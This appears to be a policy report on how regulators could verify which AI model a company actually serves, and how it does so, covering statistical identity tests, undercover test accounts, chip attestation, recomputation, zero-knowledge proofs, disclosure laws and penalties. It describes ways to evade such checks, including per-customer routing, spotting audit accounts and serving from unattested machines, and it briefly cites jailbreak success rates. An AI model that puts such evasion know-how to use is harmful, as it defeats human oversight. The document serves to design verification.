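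If a regulator tests a compliant service every day on each of five platforms, a 5% false-alarm rate will produce about 91 false alarms a year. If the regulator acts only when a second, independent test also fails, the number drops to about five. But repeating a test reduces only errors due to chance, and a missing space or an extra system prompt will cause the same failure every time.

A regulator that acted on such an error could take a model away from millions of people, and the company might well sue. After a few mistakes, courts and companies would also be slower to believe a correct result. Wang and colleagues warn that a failed test is not proof of substitution or misconduct. The regulator would be safer treating a failure as grounds to demand an explanation and inspect the company's change history, and imposing penalties only on the basis of what it found.

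### Finding a small share of substituted answers

A company can make substitution much harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed model with those from the original. When the compressed model supplied 20% of the answers, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. A company can also withhold data that would help a checker. Token probabilities give much stronger evidence than text, but several major providers removed or restricted features that exposed these probabilities after researchers used those features to reconstruct models' full outputs.

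Newer tests do better. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that requests random numbers and strings, because models have different biases when generating random output. If the substitute often gives answers that the approved model almost never gives, the number of requests needed follows the 3/(pr) rule for sampling rare breaches. Here p is the share of answers that come from the substitute, and r is the share of the substitute's answers that the approved model would almost never give. With p at 1% and r at one half, 600 requests would be enough. If the two models' answers overlap heavily, the number needed grows with 1/p², so halving the share of substituted answers quadruples it.

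In the researchers' tests on 17 commercial models, about 64 requests were typically enough to rank a service with 5% substitution above an honest one 95% of the time. At 40% substitution, eight were enough. A usable audit needs more requests because it must also limit false alarms. With 80 requests, the researchers' audit detected 30% substitution 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That result excludes 54 of the 272 combinations, many of them pairing closely related models, which the researchers had judged too hard to tell apart.

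The API-TAIL results show the same difficulty. The table gives the chance that a test of 200 requests would catch a service that secretly answered 10% of requests with a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a cheaper design | 73% | 100% |
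| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

In 13 of the 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length that Mei and colleagues tried, power was at least 69%. That is a large improvement, since the MMD and rank tests detected nothing at this level in the main comparisons when set to tolerate the same honest variation. But a developer that broke its conditions would probably serve a close relative of the approved model, such as an updated version that the regulator had not yet seen, and close relatives are the hardest to detect.

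### A reference copy of a closed model

Most of these experiments used open models. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, but a regulator could check a reseller by comparing its service with the developer's own. Wang and colleagues did this for nine OpenAI models sold through the reseller OpenRouter, and all nine matched OpenAI's service. To check the developer itself, however, the regulator would need a copy of the model that the developer could not secretly change.

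When the regulator approves a model, it could require the developer to deposit a copy, including the system prompt, classifiers and routing rules as well as the weights. The developer would have to update the copy with every permitted change, because otherwise a permitted change to the system prompt could look like a breach. The regulator would need enough powerful chips to run the copy, and very good security, since thieves and foreign spies would have a second place to steal the weights from.

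A cheaper option is to keep a set of the model's answers instead of the model itself. Before approval, the regulator could send 2,500 secret prompts to the model and store ten answers to each. If each test used 25 fresh prompts, the set would last for 100 tests, or about two a week for a year. The regulator would have to supervise the machines while collecting the answers, so that the developer could not substitute another model or record the prompts. Stored answers are enough for an MMD test, but the rank test and API-TAIL need the model itself to calculate probabilities. The regulator would also have to collect a new set after each major update.

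*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that also begins before release but doesn't require the auditor to rerun the model for each check. It uses the short summaries of reasoning that some models show users. The auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary for each model, then trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those words slightly more often. Later, the auditor counts those words in public summaries. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the method caught an average of at least 97.5% of model substitutions in each of three subject areas.

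The experiments used small models, with at most 7 billion parameters. Rewriting the summaries reduced the average detection rate in mathematics to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate another model's summaries passed 63% of the time. The developer must agree to run the add-on. The test covers only the summary, so a company could produce the summary with the approved model and the answer with another. Attestation by the chips could give stronger evidence that the same model produced both, but it also needs the developer's cooperation.

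### The breaches a regulator would look for

The companies in these studies had a reason to give many customers a cheaper model than they had paid for. A safety regulator would more often worry that a few customers were getting a more capable model or weaker safeguards than the conditions allow, and those customers would have no reason to complain.

An identity test might not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. They share the same weights, so they should give much the same answers to ordinary prompts, except when one triggers Fable's classifiers. If a customer secretly received Mythos 5, the model would therefore pass the test. Zhu and colleagues could detect hidden prompts that removed safety limits because those prompts also changed everyday answers, but switching off a classifier may change only the answers to dangerous requests. A tester would have to send such requests to notice the change.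 AgentProv's tolerance of hidden system prompts helps avoid false accusations, but it could become a weakness if a developer used a prompt to loosen the rules.

The number of test accounts matters as well as the number of requests. If a company chooses at random which requests go to another model, a regulator can eventually detect this with one account. But if the company chooses by customer, the regulator will detect nothing unless it tests from an affected account, however many requests it sends. Suppose 50 accounts in a million get an unrestricted version. Even if the regulator's 1,000 test accounts were as likely as any others to be among them, there would be only a 5% chance that at least one was. In practice, a salesperson would probably arrange such access privately, so the chance would be close to zero.

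Outside testing is much better at detecting broad changes. If a developer tried an unapproved version on a random 5% of its customers, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 60 test accounts received it. At 200 requests per account, the regulator would send 12,000 in total. The API-TAIL audits cost less than 16 cents each, so 60 would cost under $10 at the same prices, though frontier models are more expensive. The regulator could expect up to four false alarms among the 60 accounts and would have to retest those that failed.

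### Test accounts that look ordinary

Volkswagen's software recognised laboratory tests, and an AI company could similarly try to detect audits. Asking for the same Wikipedia continuation ten times, or for dozens of random digits, could reveal an audit because few customers do this. The rank test and API-TAIL are harder to spot because they use ordinary prompts and need only one answer to each. A regulator should also keep some of its questions secret and replace them often. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one's choices of tool, and it passed on the tasks it had practised but failed on new ones.

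The accounts must also look ordinary. A new account that pays with a government card, sends 200 unrelated questions in an hour and then stops would be easy to identify. The regulator could hide the test better by spreading the same questions over 20 accounts and two weeks, mixed with normal use, but each account would supply only ten answers, too few to show that that account was getting a different model. A regulator worried about special treatment would need to keep each account active for months to collect enough answers without attracting attention.

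Anyone can open a basic account, but undercover testing of restricted services would probably need a law. For example, a tester with an invented company would have to deceive both OpenAI and its verification firm to pass the business checks for OpenAI's Daybreak tiers, and could break the terms of service. A statute could let the regulator use assumed identities, protect its testers from lawsuits and forbid verification firms from warning the developer. Tobacco regulation provides a precedent, as American officials send people under the legal age into shops to see whether staff will sell to them.

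The same law could forbid developers from identifying test accounts or treating them differently. A routing rule that singled out suspected testers would then break the law even if the regulator never caught the company serving the wrong model. An outside tester would struggle to prove that such a rule existed, but an inspector with access to the company's code could look for it.

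## The case for cryptographic and hardware proof of which model is running

An outside tester must infer which model is running from its answers, and an inspector depends heavily on the company's records. Supporters of technical proof want evidence that is very hard for the company to forge and that a regulator could check without holding the weights or reading users' conversations. They don't count a log signed by the company as proof. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes such a log as a statement by the party whose cheating the checker wants to detect.

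Three methods could provide better evidence of which model is running. A secure chip can sign a statement of what it has loaded, a checker can rerun a sample of past answers, or the developer can supply a mathematical proof that an answer came from the approved weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

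### Attestation by a secure chip

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter while it runs. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip. A regulator could use it as follows:

1. When the regulator approves a model, the developer computes a hash of the weights and another of the serving software, including the system prompt, classifiers and routing rules. The regulator puts both on an approved list.
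2. When a machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it. That software then hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. A checker sends the machine a new random number.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with this number, so the developer can't reuse an old statement. It also signs an encryption key that exists only inside the protected area.
5. The checker verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the hashes with the approved list, and encrypts its request with the machine's key.

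The encryption key prevents the developer from showing the checker an approved machine and answering from a different one. But a matching hash shows only that the software is the version on the list. Somebody still has to read the code to make sure it can't pass requests to another machine or load extra weights. The regulator would also have to update the list after every edit to the system prompt.

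Apple has used attestation since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system as a way to keep users' data private, but the mechanism would also suit a deployment condition. Apple promised to publish the software of every production build and to record it in a log that allows additions but no edits. Users' devices send data only to servers that can attest to running listed software, according to a passage of Apple's announcement quoted by Willison (2024). The devices would therefore send no data to a server running an unlisted build, even if Apple had installed it.

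The security firm Trail of Bits approved of the secure hardware in its review, *PCC* (2024), but warned that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A company that controls the keys and runs the service could, in principle, sign a false statement. In June 2026 Apple announced a new Siri that uses a custom version of Google's Gemini and runs on Nvidia chips, as Stan (2026) reported in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*. Attesting those machines would presumably depend partly on Nvidia, which has less reason than Apple to lie about Apple's service. If Google attested Gemini on chips of its own design, it would control both the keys and the service, as Apple originally did.

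Attestation slows a service much less than a cryptographic proof does, as Cai and colleagues note, but few customers can get it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern models in use, found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered attested answers through its API. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such service. The review judged that companies could comply with a mandate within two to three years by adapting existing infrastructure.

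The variety of chips could make attestation harder. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia and AMD processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, according to a company video that Willison transcribed. Song points out that attestation designed for particular Nvidia-style secure processors does not extend to TPUs or Trainium. A condition that required attestation everywhere might force a developer to move much of its traffic to chips that support it.

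Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted secrets from several makers' secure chips, which has weakened trust in attestation. Intel and AMD have replied that their protections are not meant to stop such attacks. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the declared scope of its H100 chip's protections. That is a reasonable answer to a cloud customer worried about hackers, but much less reassuring to a regulator, because the company under suspicion may own the building where the chips are.

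### Rerunning a sample of logged answers

A checker can avoid relying on secure chips by rerunning some of the requests sent to the model. The developer logs every request and answer, along with the seed used to generate the model's random choices. Each hour it sends the regulator a hash of the whole log. The regulator then chooses entries at random for a checker to rerun on the approved weights. If the developer knew which entries would be checked before it sent the hash, it could replace the answers that would reveal it had used a different model.

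Rerunning a model to check an answer takes less computing time than generating the answer. A model normally writes one token at a time, but a checker already has the full text and can process it all at once. *DiFR* reports that checking typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation.

Rerunning the same model on the same prompt may still give a different output, because chips round their results and so the order of additions matters. If a chip kept three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. The order can depend on how many other requests the chip is processing. In one experiment that *DiFR* cites, a large model received the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and gave 80 different answers.

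*TOPLOC* (2025) deals with rounding by storing a small fingerprint of the model's internal activations, which the checker compares with those from the rerun. The fingerprints take 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 4.8 terabytes a day for a billion 600-token answers. In its experiments, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. However, *DiFR* reports that *TOPLOC*'s fixed threshold fails on small changes such as compressed weights.

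*DiFR* also identifies a loophole in such fingerprints. A developer could generate an answer with a forbidden model, run the text through the approved one and record the fingerprint. The rerun would then match, because the fingerprint shows how the approved model processes the text, not which model generated it.

*DiFR* closes most of this loophole with the seed. For each possible next token i, many services add random noise gᵢ to the model's score ℓᵢ and choose the token with the highest total:

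zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Suppose the temperature T is 1, two tokens score 2.0 and 1.5, and the seed gives them noise of 0.3 and 1.1. Their totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the approved model should choose the second token. If the log contains the first, the checker records a gap of 0.3. Rounding might cause a gap of 0.01 but is unlikely to cause one of 0.3, and a forbidden model will produce many gaps that large.

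In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It was worse at detecting small changes when an honest provider could be using more than one type of chip, because the checker then had to tolerate more rounding noise.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) showed that a checker can often predict the rounding if the developer records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the model across chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. In a test on one of the main components of a small model, all 71 million of the program's intermediate values matched the chip's exactly.

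With exact matching, a rerun either passes or fails, and the developer can't blame a difference on noise. Cankaya's program so far covers only Nvidia chips. It doesn't yet handle the mixture-of-experts design common in frontier models, in which each token uses only some of the weights. A regulator would also have to ban a few older software routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

Reruns are already used outside regulation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model partly on computers its organisers did not trust. The organisers used TOPLOC to check random batches of answers and penalised contributors whose work failed the check. A developer might also want reruns to find faults in its own systems. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a fault that had gone unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

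Plain recomputation does not keep the weights and users' conversations secret, because the checker needs both. *EigenAI* (2026) combines recomputation with secure hardware. The operator stores encrypted records, and if somebody challenges an answer, verifiers recompute it inside a trusted execution environment. A regulator could instead rerun the sample on a supervised machine in the developer's building. Neither arrangement works for customers whose conversations the developer does not keep.

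### How many answers to rerun

Suppose a service gives a billion answers a day and its developer secretly uses another model for 0.1% of them. A checker who reruns about 3,000 answers chosen at random has a 95% chance of including at least one substituted answer, and rerunning about 4,600 raises the chance to 99%. Three thousand answers are 0.0003% of the day's total, and rerunning them would take about the same share of the service's computing if each rerun used as much as the original, or less if the checker processes whole texts at once.

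Cankaya works through a similar case with 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The arithmetic alone would keep about three server processors busy for a day. Imitating another chip's rounding would multiply the computation by at least ten, which is still very little for a regulator.

Rarer substitutions take more reruns to detect. Detecting one that affected one answer in a million would take about 0.3% of the service's computing. A regulator could spread the reruns over time. By doing 3,000 a day over 100 days, it would have a 95% chance of catching a substitution in 0.001% of answers.

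These figures assume the checker can classify each answer correctly. A sample of 3,000 would contain about three substituted answers, and a test that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine ones would add about 30 false alarms. The checker would have to retest all 33 or so more strictly, which is a good reason to require the records needed for exact matching.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm which model produced an answer without rerunning the model or holding its weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. The regulator would have to supervise this step once, to make sure the committed weights are the approved ones. For each answer to be proved, the developer then records every intermediate value in the calculation and builds a proof that each step follows from the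 last. Anyone with the commitment, the request and the answer can check the proof.

Checking can be much quicker than repeating the calculation because a few random tests will expose an error. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The developer says their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), though the last number should be 50. The checker picks a random vector r = (3, 5) and compares A(Br) with Cr. A(Br) is (167, 379) and Cr is (167, 384), so the claim is false. With large matrices, this check takes far less work than multiplying A by B. Modern proof systems run similar but more elaborate tests on values the developer has committed to, so the checker never sees the matrices.

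Cryptographic proofs of which model is running have become much faster to produce. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, after 986 seconds of preparing commitments. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take 18 days. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a whole answer at once and takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM. In the same month, Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles a much larger model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

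| System | Largest model proved | Cost of a proof | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per pass | Too slow for long answers |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one chip; 41 to 50 times the normal calculation across its tests | Not zero-knowledge, so repeated proofs would leak closed weights |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | 70 to 95 times the normal time to read the same text | Measured on 1,024 tokens; by default proves only the next token |

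Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so for now Sable suits open models. FlashProve hides the weights, and Anthropic's researchers verified its protocol, though not all of its code, in the proof-checking language Lean. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, called the release "intermediate progress".

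Proving every answer would be too expensive. A Sable proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so proving a billion requests a day would cost $64 million a day. Proving a random sample of 3,000 answers would cost about $192. At FlashProve's overhead, that sample would add less than 0.03% to the service's computing. The main obstacle to sampling is now the length of requests, since the average request in Cankaya's example has 6,000 tokens and FlashProve's published tests stop at 1,024.

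Both new systems also produce proofs for a slightly different model from the one companies normally serve. They replace ordinary rounded arithmetic with exact whole numbers, which changes some answers. The most likely token differed from the original model's at 13.7% of positions in one test of Sable's version, and at 6.8% and 9.4% in two tests of FlashProve's. An honest developer that served the ordinary model could therefore fail to prove many of its answers. To avoid this, it would have to serve the whole-number version, which in Solberg's tests on two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on two standard benchmarks.

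Designs that need less computation generally prove less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a random selection of a model's layers, and reached 70 billion parameters in a single run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) opens selected paths through the network and cuts verification time from 2.36 seconds to about 12 milliseconds. Song's system works with ordinary rounded arithmetic by sampling parts of the calculation and allowing small errors. But at its default settings, a developer could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Stricter settings require more samples and more computation for each proof.

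### Comparing the three methods

| | Attestation | Recomputation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | A particular machine loaded the listed weights and software | The sampled answers match the approved weights | The proved answers follow from the committed weights |
| Added cost | Low | About 0.0003% of computing to catch 0.1% substitution, plus storage | Roughly 40 to 95 times the normal calculation for each answer proved |
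| What the checker must trust | The chip maker, and that nobody has tampered with the chip | The people who hold the weights and conversations | The cryptography and the software that implements it |
| Readiness for a frontier service | Apple uses it; other large services may need two to three years | Works on open models; closed ones would need new logs and a secure place for reruns | Prototypes that could cover samples of short requests |

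A regulator that wanted results soon would probably start with recomputation, which needs no new chips and little computing. It could add attestation as data centres replace their hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs are most attractive where neither side will let the other hold the weights or the conversations, as might happen between rival countries.

### Machines that produce no proof

All three methods can miss a model running on machines they don't cover. A developer could run the approved model on 9,990 machines that can attest to it and an unrestricted version on ten others. Every signature would be genuine, and every logged answer would pass a rerun. Song states that a proof shows the developer holds a valid record of the calculation, but not which processor did it.

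If substituted answers make up a share p of all traffic and the developer logs a share c of them, the chance of finding one in k reruns is roughly 1 − (1 − cp)ᵏ. If the developer logs none of them, c is zero, so the chance is also zero and more reruns would not help.

Apple's design avoids part of this problem by having the user's device require the attestation. That works when the user benefits from the check, but a customer with secret access to an unrestricted model could use software that does not require attestation.

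To get a complete record, the regulator would need a list of every machine able to run the model and regular attestations from each. It could also place a network tap, a device that copies all traffic in and out of a server, and compare that traffic with the log. Inspectors could reconcile the log with billing and computing records. All of this depends on finding the machines first, which cryptography cannot do.

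Cankaya's method can sometimes expose hidden work on a machine that the regulator knows about. If the developer processed five requests together and reported only four, the fifth could change the rounding in the others. The method can miss hidden requests, though, because some group sizes produce identical results. When the model was reading texts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the number of requests usually made no difference.

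### Who asked, and what the answer contained

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, so a proof of the weights alone would not distinguish them. The approved list also has to include the classifiers and the software that acts on their decisions. Attestation can cover these fairly easily because the chip hashes them with everything else. In Song's system, an external classifier needs its own commitment. Even a perfect proof that the classifier ran would not show that it stopped every dangerous answer.

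The user's identity is even harder to verify. A developer could program an attested machine to answer only when a request carries a valid key for the right user tier. The attestation would then be good evidence that the software checked the key, but a contractor who had borrowed the key would also pass.

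## The case that most conditions cannot be confirmed and other tools should carry the weight

An inspector's list of accounts, an outside test and an attested machine can all fail to catch a contractor using a borrowed key. Sceptics conclude from cases like this that regulators will never be able to confirm compliance with most deployment conditions, but they disagree about what to do. Some expect powerful models to reach almost everyone soon, whatever the conditions, and would focus on disclosure, incident reports, liability and society's defences. Others think that a regulator who can't tell whether a company is keeping a condition should assume that it isn't, and should decide before release whether the model would be acceptable without any conditions.

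### Restricting models that others will soon match

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the broadest statement of the first view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research nonprofit called STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences beyond alignment (making models behave as intended) and non-proliferation (keeping models from spreading). They argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it, is the most neglected of these defences and "must become central". If they are right about availability, a condition on one company's model will do little once people can get a similar model elsewhere.

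Security specialists made the argument more pointedly in June, when the government's ban cut off their access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, led an open letter to the Commerce Secretary. The letter argued that other leading models shared the weakness Amazon had found, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). It also said that Chinese open models were only months behind and that the ban only deprived defenders of their best tools, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security firm ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that stronger models "aren't a genie that can be crammed back into a bottle". Katie Moussouris, another signatory, wrote after the ban ended that it had inconvenienced Chinese developers, who train their models partly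 on American models' outputs, but "did not slow them down".

Many of these critics run companies that use or sell security tools, so they had a commercial interest in getting the models back. They also know better than most people how defenders use the models. Their letter was less sweeping than some of the comments around it. The signatories disagreed about whether governments should regulate AI, but agreed that any controls should come from a transparent, democratic process based on scientific evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that Josh Kamdjou, founder of the email security company Sublime Security, opposed restricting Mythos for the moment but thought a time for it might come.

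The security critics mostly disputed whether the ban reduced risk. If they are right, regulators should spend less on checking such conditions, but that doesn't make checking them impossible.

### How far behind open models are

The argument depends heavily on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Anyone can run an open model without classifiers or account checks, and its developer can't withdraw it.

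Researchers have measured the gap between open-weight models and the frontier in several ways. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), used 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks for the model to attack. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured the gap in general ability by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open model's score.

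| Measure, 2026 | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks (July) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks (July) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, hacking index (October) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general ability (3 December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, general ability, best American open model (3 December) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

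AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests open models are catching up. The trend in general ability is less clear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Open models can also be far cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

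These figures may understate how long a restriction stays useful. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a model restricted to vetted partners could be further ahead than any on public sale. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and concluded that it was probably the best open model at hacking but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns against applying its results to abilities other than hacking, so a regulator deciding whether to restrict help with biology would need a separate measurement.

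Even so, closed models' lead of about six months over open ones leaves little time for slow checks. Under the six-monthly reporting in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, the first report on a restricted model could arrive just as an open model matched it. Each new closed model would give the regulator a new lead to protect, but the regulator would also have to start checking again.

### What the state laws require

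California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is the best-known attempt to regulate frontier AI mainly through disclosure. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must:

- publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it releases it, including any general restrictions on the model's use
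- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
- give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and not punish those who raise them

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues write that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

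These rules can work even if the state does not know who is using a model. Suppose a developer publishes a framework promising that only vetted security teams will get a version without classifiers. If a leaked email later shows that the developer sold that version to someone else, the attorney general can compare the email with the developer's own published promise. The developer also takes a legal risk whenever it publicly claims to have kept the promise, although SB 53 excuses a false statement made in good faith if it was reasonable at the time.

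These duties leave gaps that matter for deployment conditions. SB 53's critical safety incidents are serious events, such as a death or injury resulting from stolen weights, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A developer that quietly served an unlisted customer would usually have no incident to report. The law's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, so the salesperson who arranged the deal would probably have to rely on California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. It could therefore drop a promise about who gets access without the permission it would need to drop a regulator's condition.

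Ziosi and colleagues don't treat disclosure as a replacement for checking. They describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, in which companies design their own precautions and government bodies verify the companies' claims about those precautions. They also expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety tests before allowing its deployment.

Liability needs even less monitoring, because the injured person brings the case. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its model causes has a reason to control access whether or not anyone inspects it. But the injured person must usually show that the model contributed to the harm, which is difficult if the attacker left no logs. A disaster could also cost more than the company is worth, and the company has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay.

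### When a breach pays

A company that weighs only money will keep a condition if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that someone detects the breach, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the breach. The chance of detection therefore has to be greater than G / F.

Suppose a developer could make $10 million in profit by selling an unrestricted model to an unapproved customer. If its framework forbids the sale and the state counts it as one violation of SB 53, the maximum fine is $1 million. The developer would keep $9 million after the fine even if the state were certain to catch it. The result depends heavily on the size of the penalty, as the table shows.

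| Maximum penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter the sale |
|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53, one violation) | No chance is high enough |
| $3 million (New York, later violation) | No chance is high enough |
| $365 million (SB 53, if a court counted each day of a year as a violation) | 2.7% |
| $1.5 billion (EU, for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue) | 0.7% |

The European figure comes from the AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models, which is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine would apply if the European Commission had ordered the company to restrict the model and the company had disobeyed.

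Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection where tests and records can't. If n employees know about the sale and each independently has a chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With ten employees and a 3% chance for each, that is 26%. If legal protection raised each employee's chance to 10%, it would be 65%, and the penalty needed to deter the sale would fall from about $38 million to about $15 million. These figures are rough because real employees influence one another, but they suggest that a sale is much riskier for the company when a whole sales team knows about it than when only two executives do.

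This arithmetic is also the main reply to the sceptics, because a regulator can deter a breach without being able to confirm compliance. If discovery would also cost the developer $200 million in cancelled contracts, even SB 53's $1 million fine would be enough to deter the breach at a 5% chance of detection. Imperfect inspections and tests are therefore worth having, as long as the company can't predict which breaches they will miss.

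But a regulator can only penalize a company for breaking a rule. If the regulator dropped its conditions on user tiers because it could not confirm compliance, a leaked email about an unlisted customer would embarrass the company but might not lead to a penalty. Deterrence also works poorly on mistakes, because an engineer who leaves a classifier off by accident has not weighed the gain against the fine. A large fine might still persuade the company to build better safeguards against such errors.

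### Defences that work whoever has the model

Supporters of resilience want protection that holds even if access limits fail completely. An experiment with GLM-5.3, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, shows what such a failure could mean for computer security. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model security fixes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could use them to read files and steal passwords from people who visited a web page.

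No condition on a closed model would have prevented this. Mozilla could make such attacks much harder by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. That would protect users regardless of the attacker or model, and anyone could check the delay by comparing the two dates.

Defences of this kind take a lot of work. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that autumn. Lambert cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain, and takes it as a sign that "the system" was working, since more people and money were going into repairs. The strain could equally mean that the teams have little capacity left. Resilience is even harder to achieve outside software, where fixes such as vaccines can't reach everyone overnight.

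Defenders therefore need time, and the best argument for restrictions that will eventually fail is that they provide it. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders with access to the closed ones. Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that it gave only to selected organisations, is some evidence for this. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious users had a comparable model. When GLM-5.3 arrived, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests.

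Fasano and colleagues were defending their own company's release policy, and finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone fixes it. Still, the defenders' head start did not require a perfect limit on access. If a few outsiders had borrowed access to Mythos Preview, most attackers would still have lacked it. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that slowing change can "buy valuable time". The June ban was a poor way to gain that time because it shut out the defenders as well.

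### Deciding before release

The sceptics who favour an earlier decision worry that conditions make it too easy for a regulator to approve a model. A regulator that would never allow unrestricted access to a dangerous model might approve it for 100 organisations. If the regulator can't tell whether the company is limiting access to those organisations, it may in effect have approved the model for everyone. Drug regulation has a similar problem, since American doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for illnesses that the regulator never considered.

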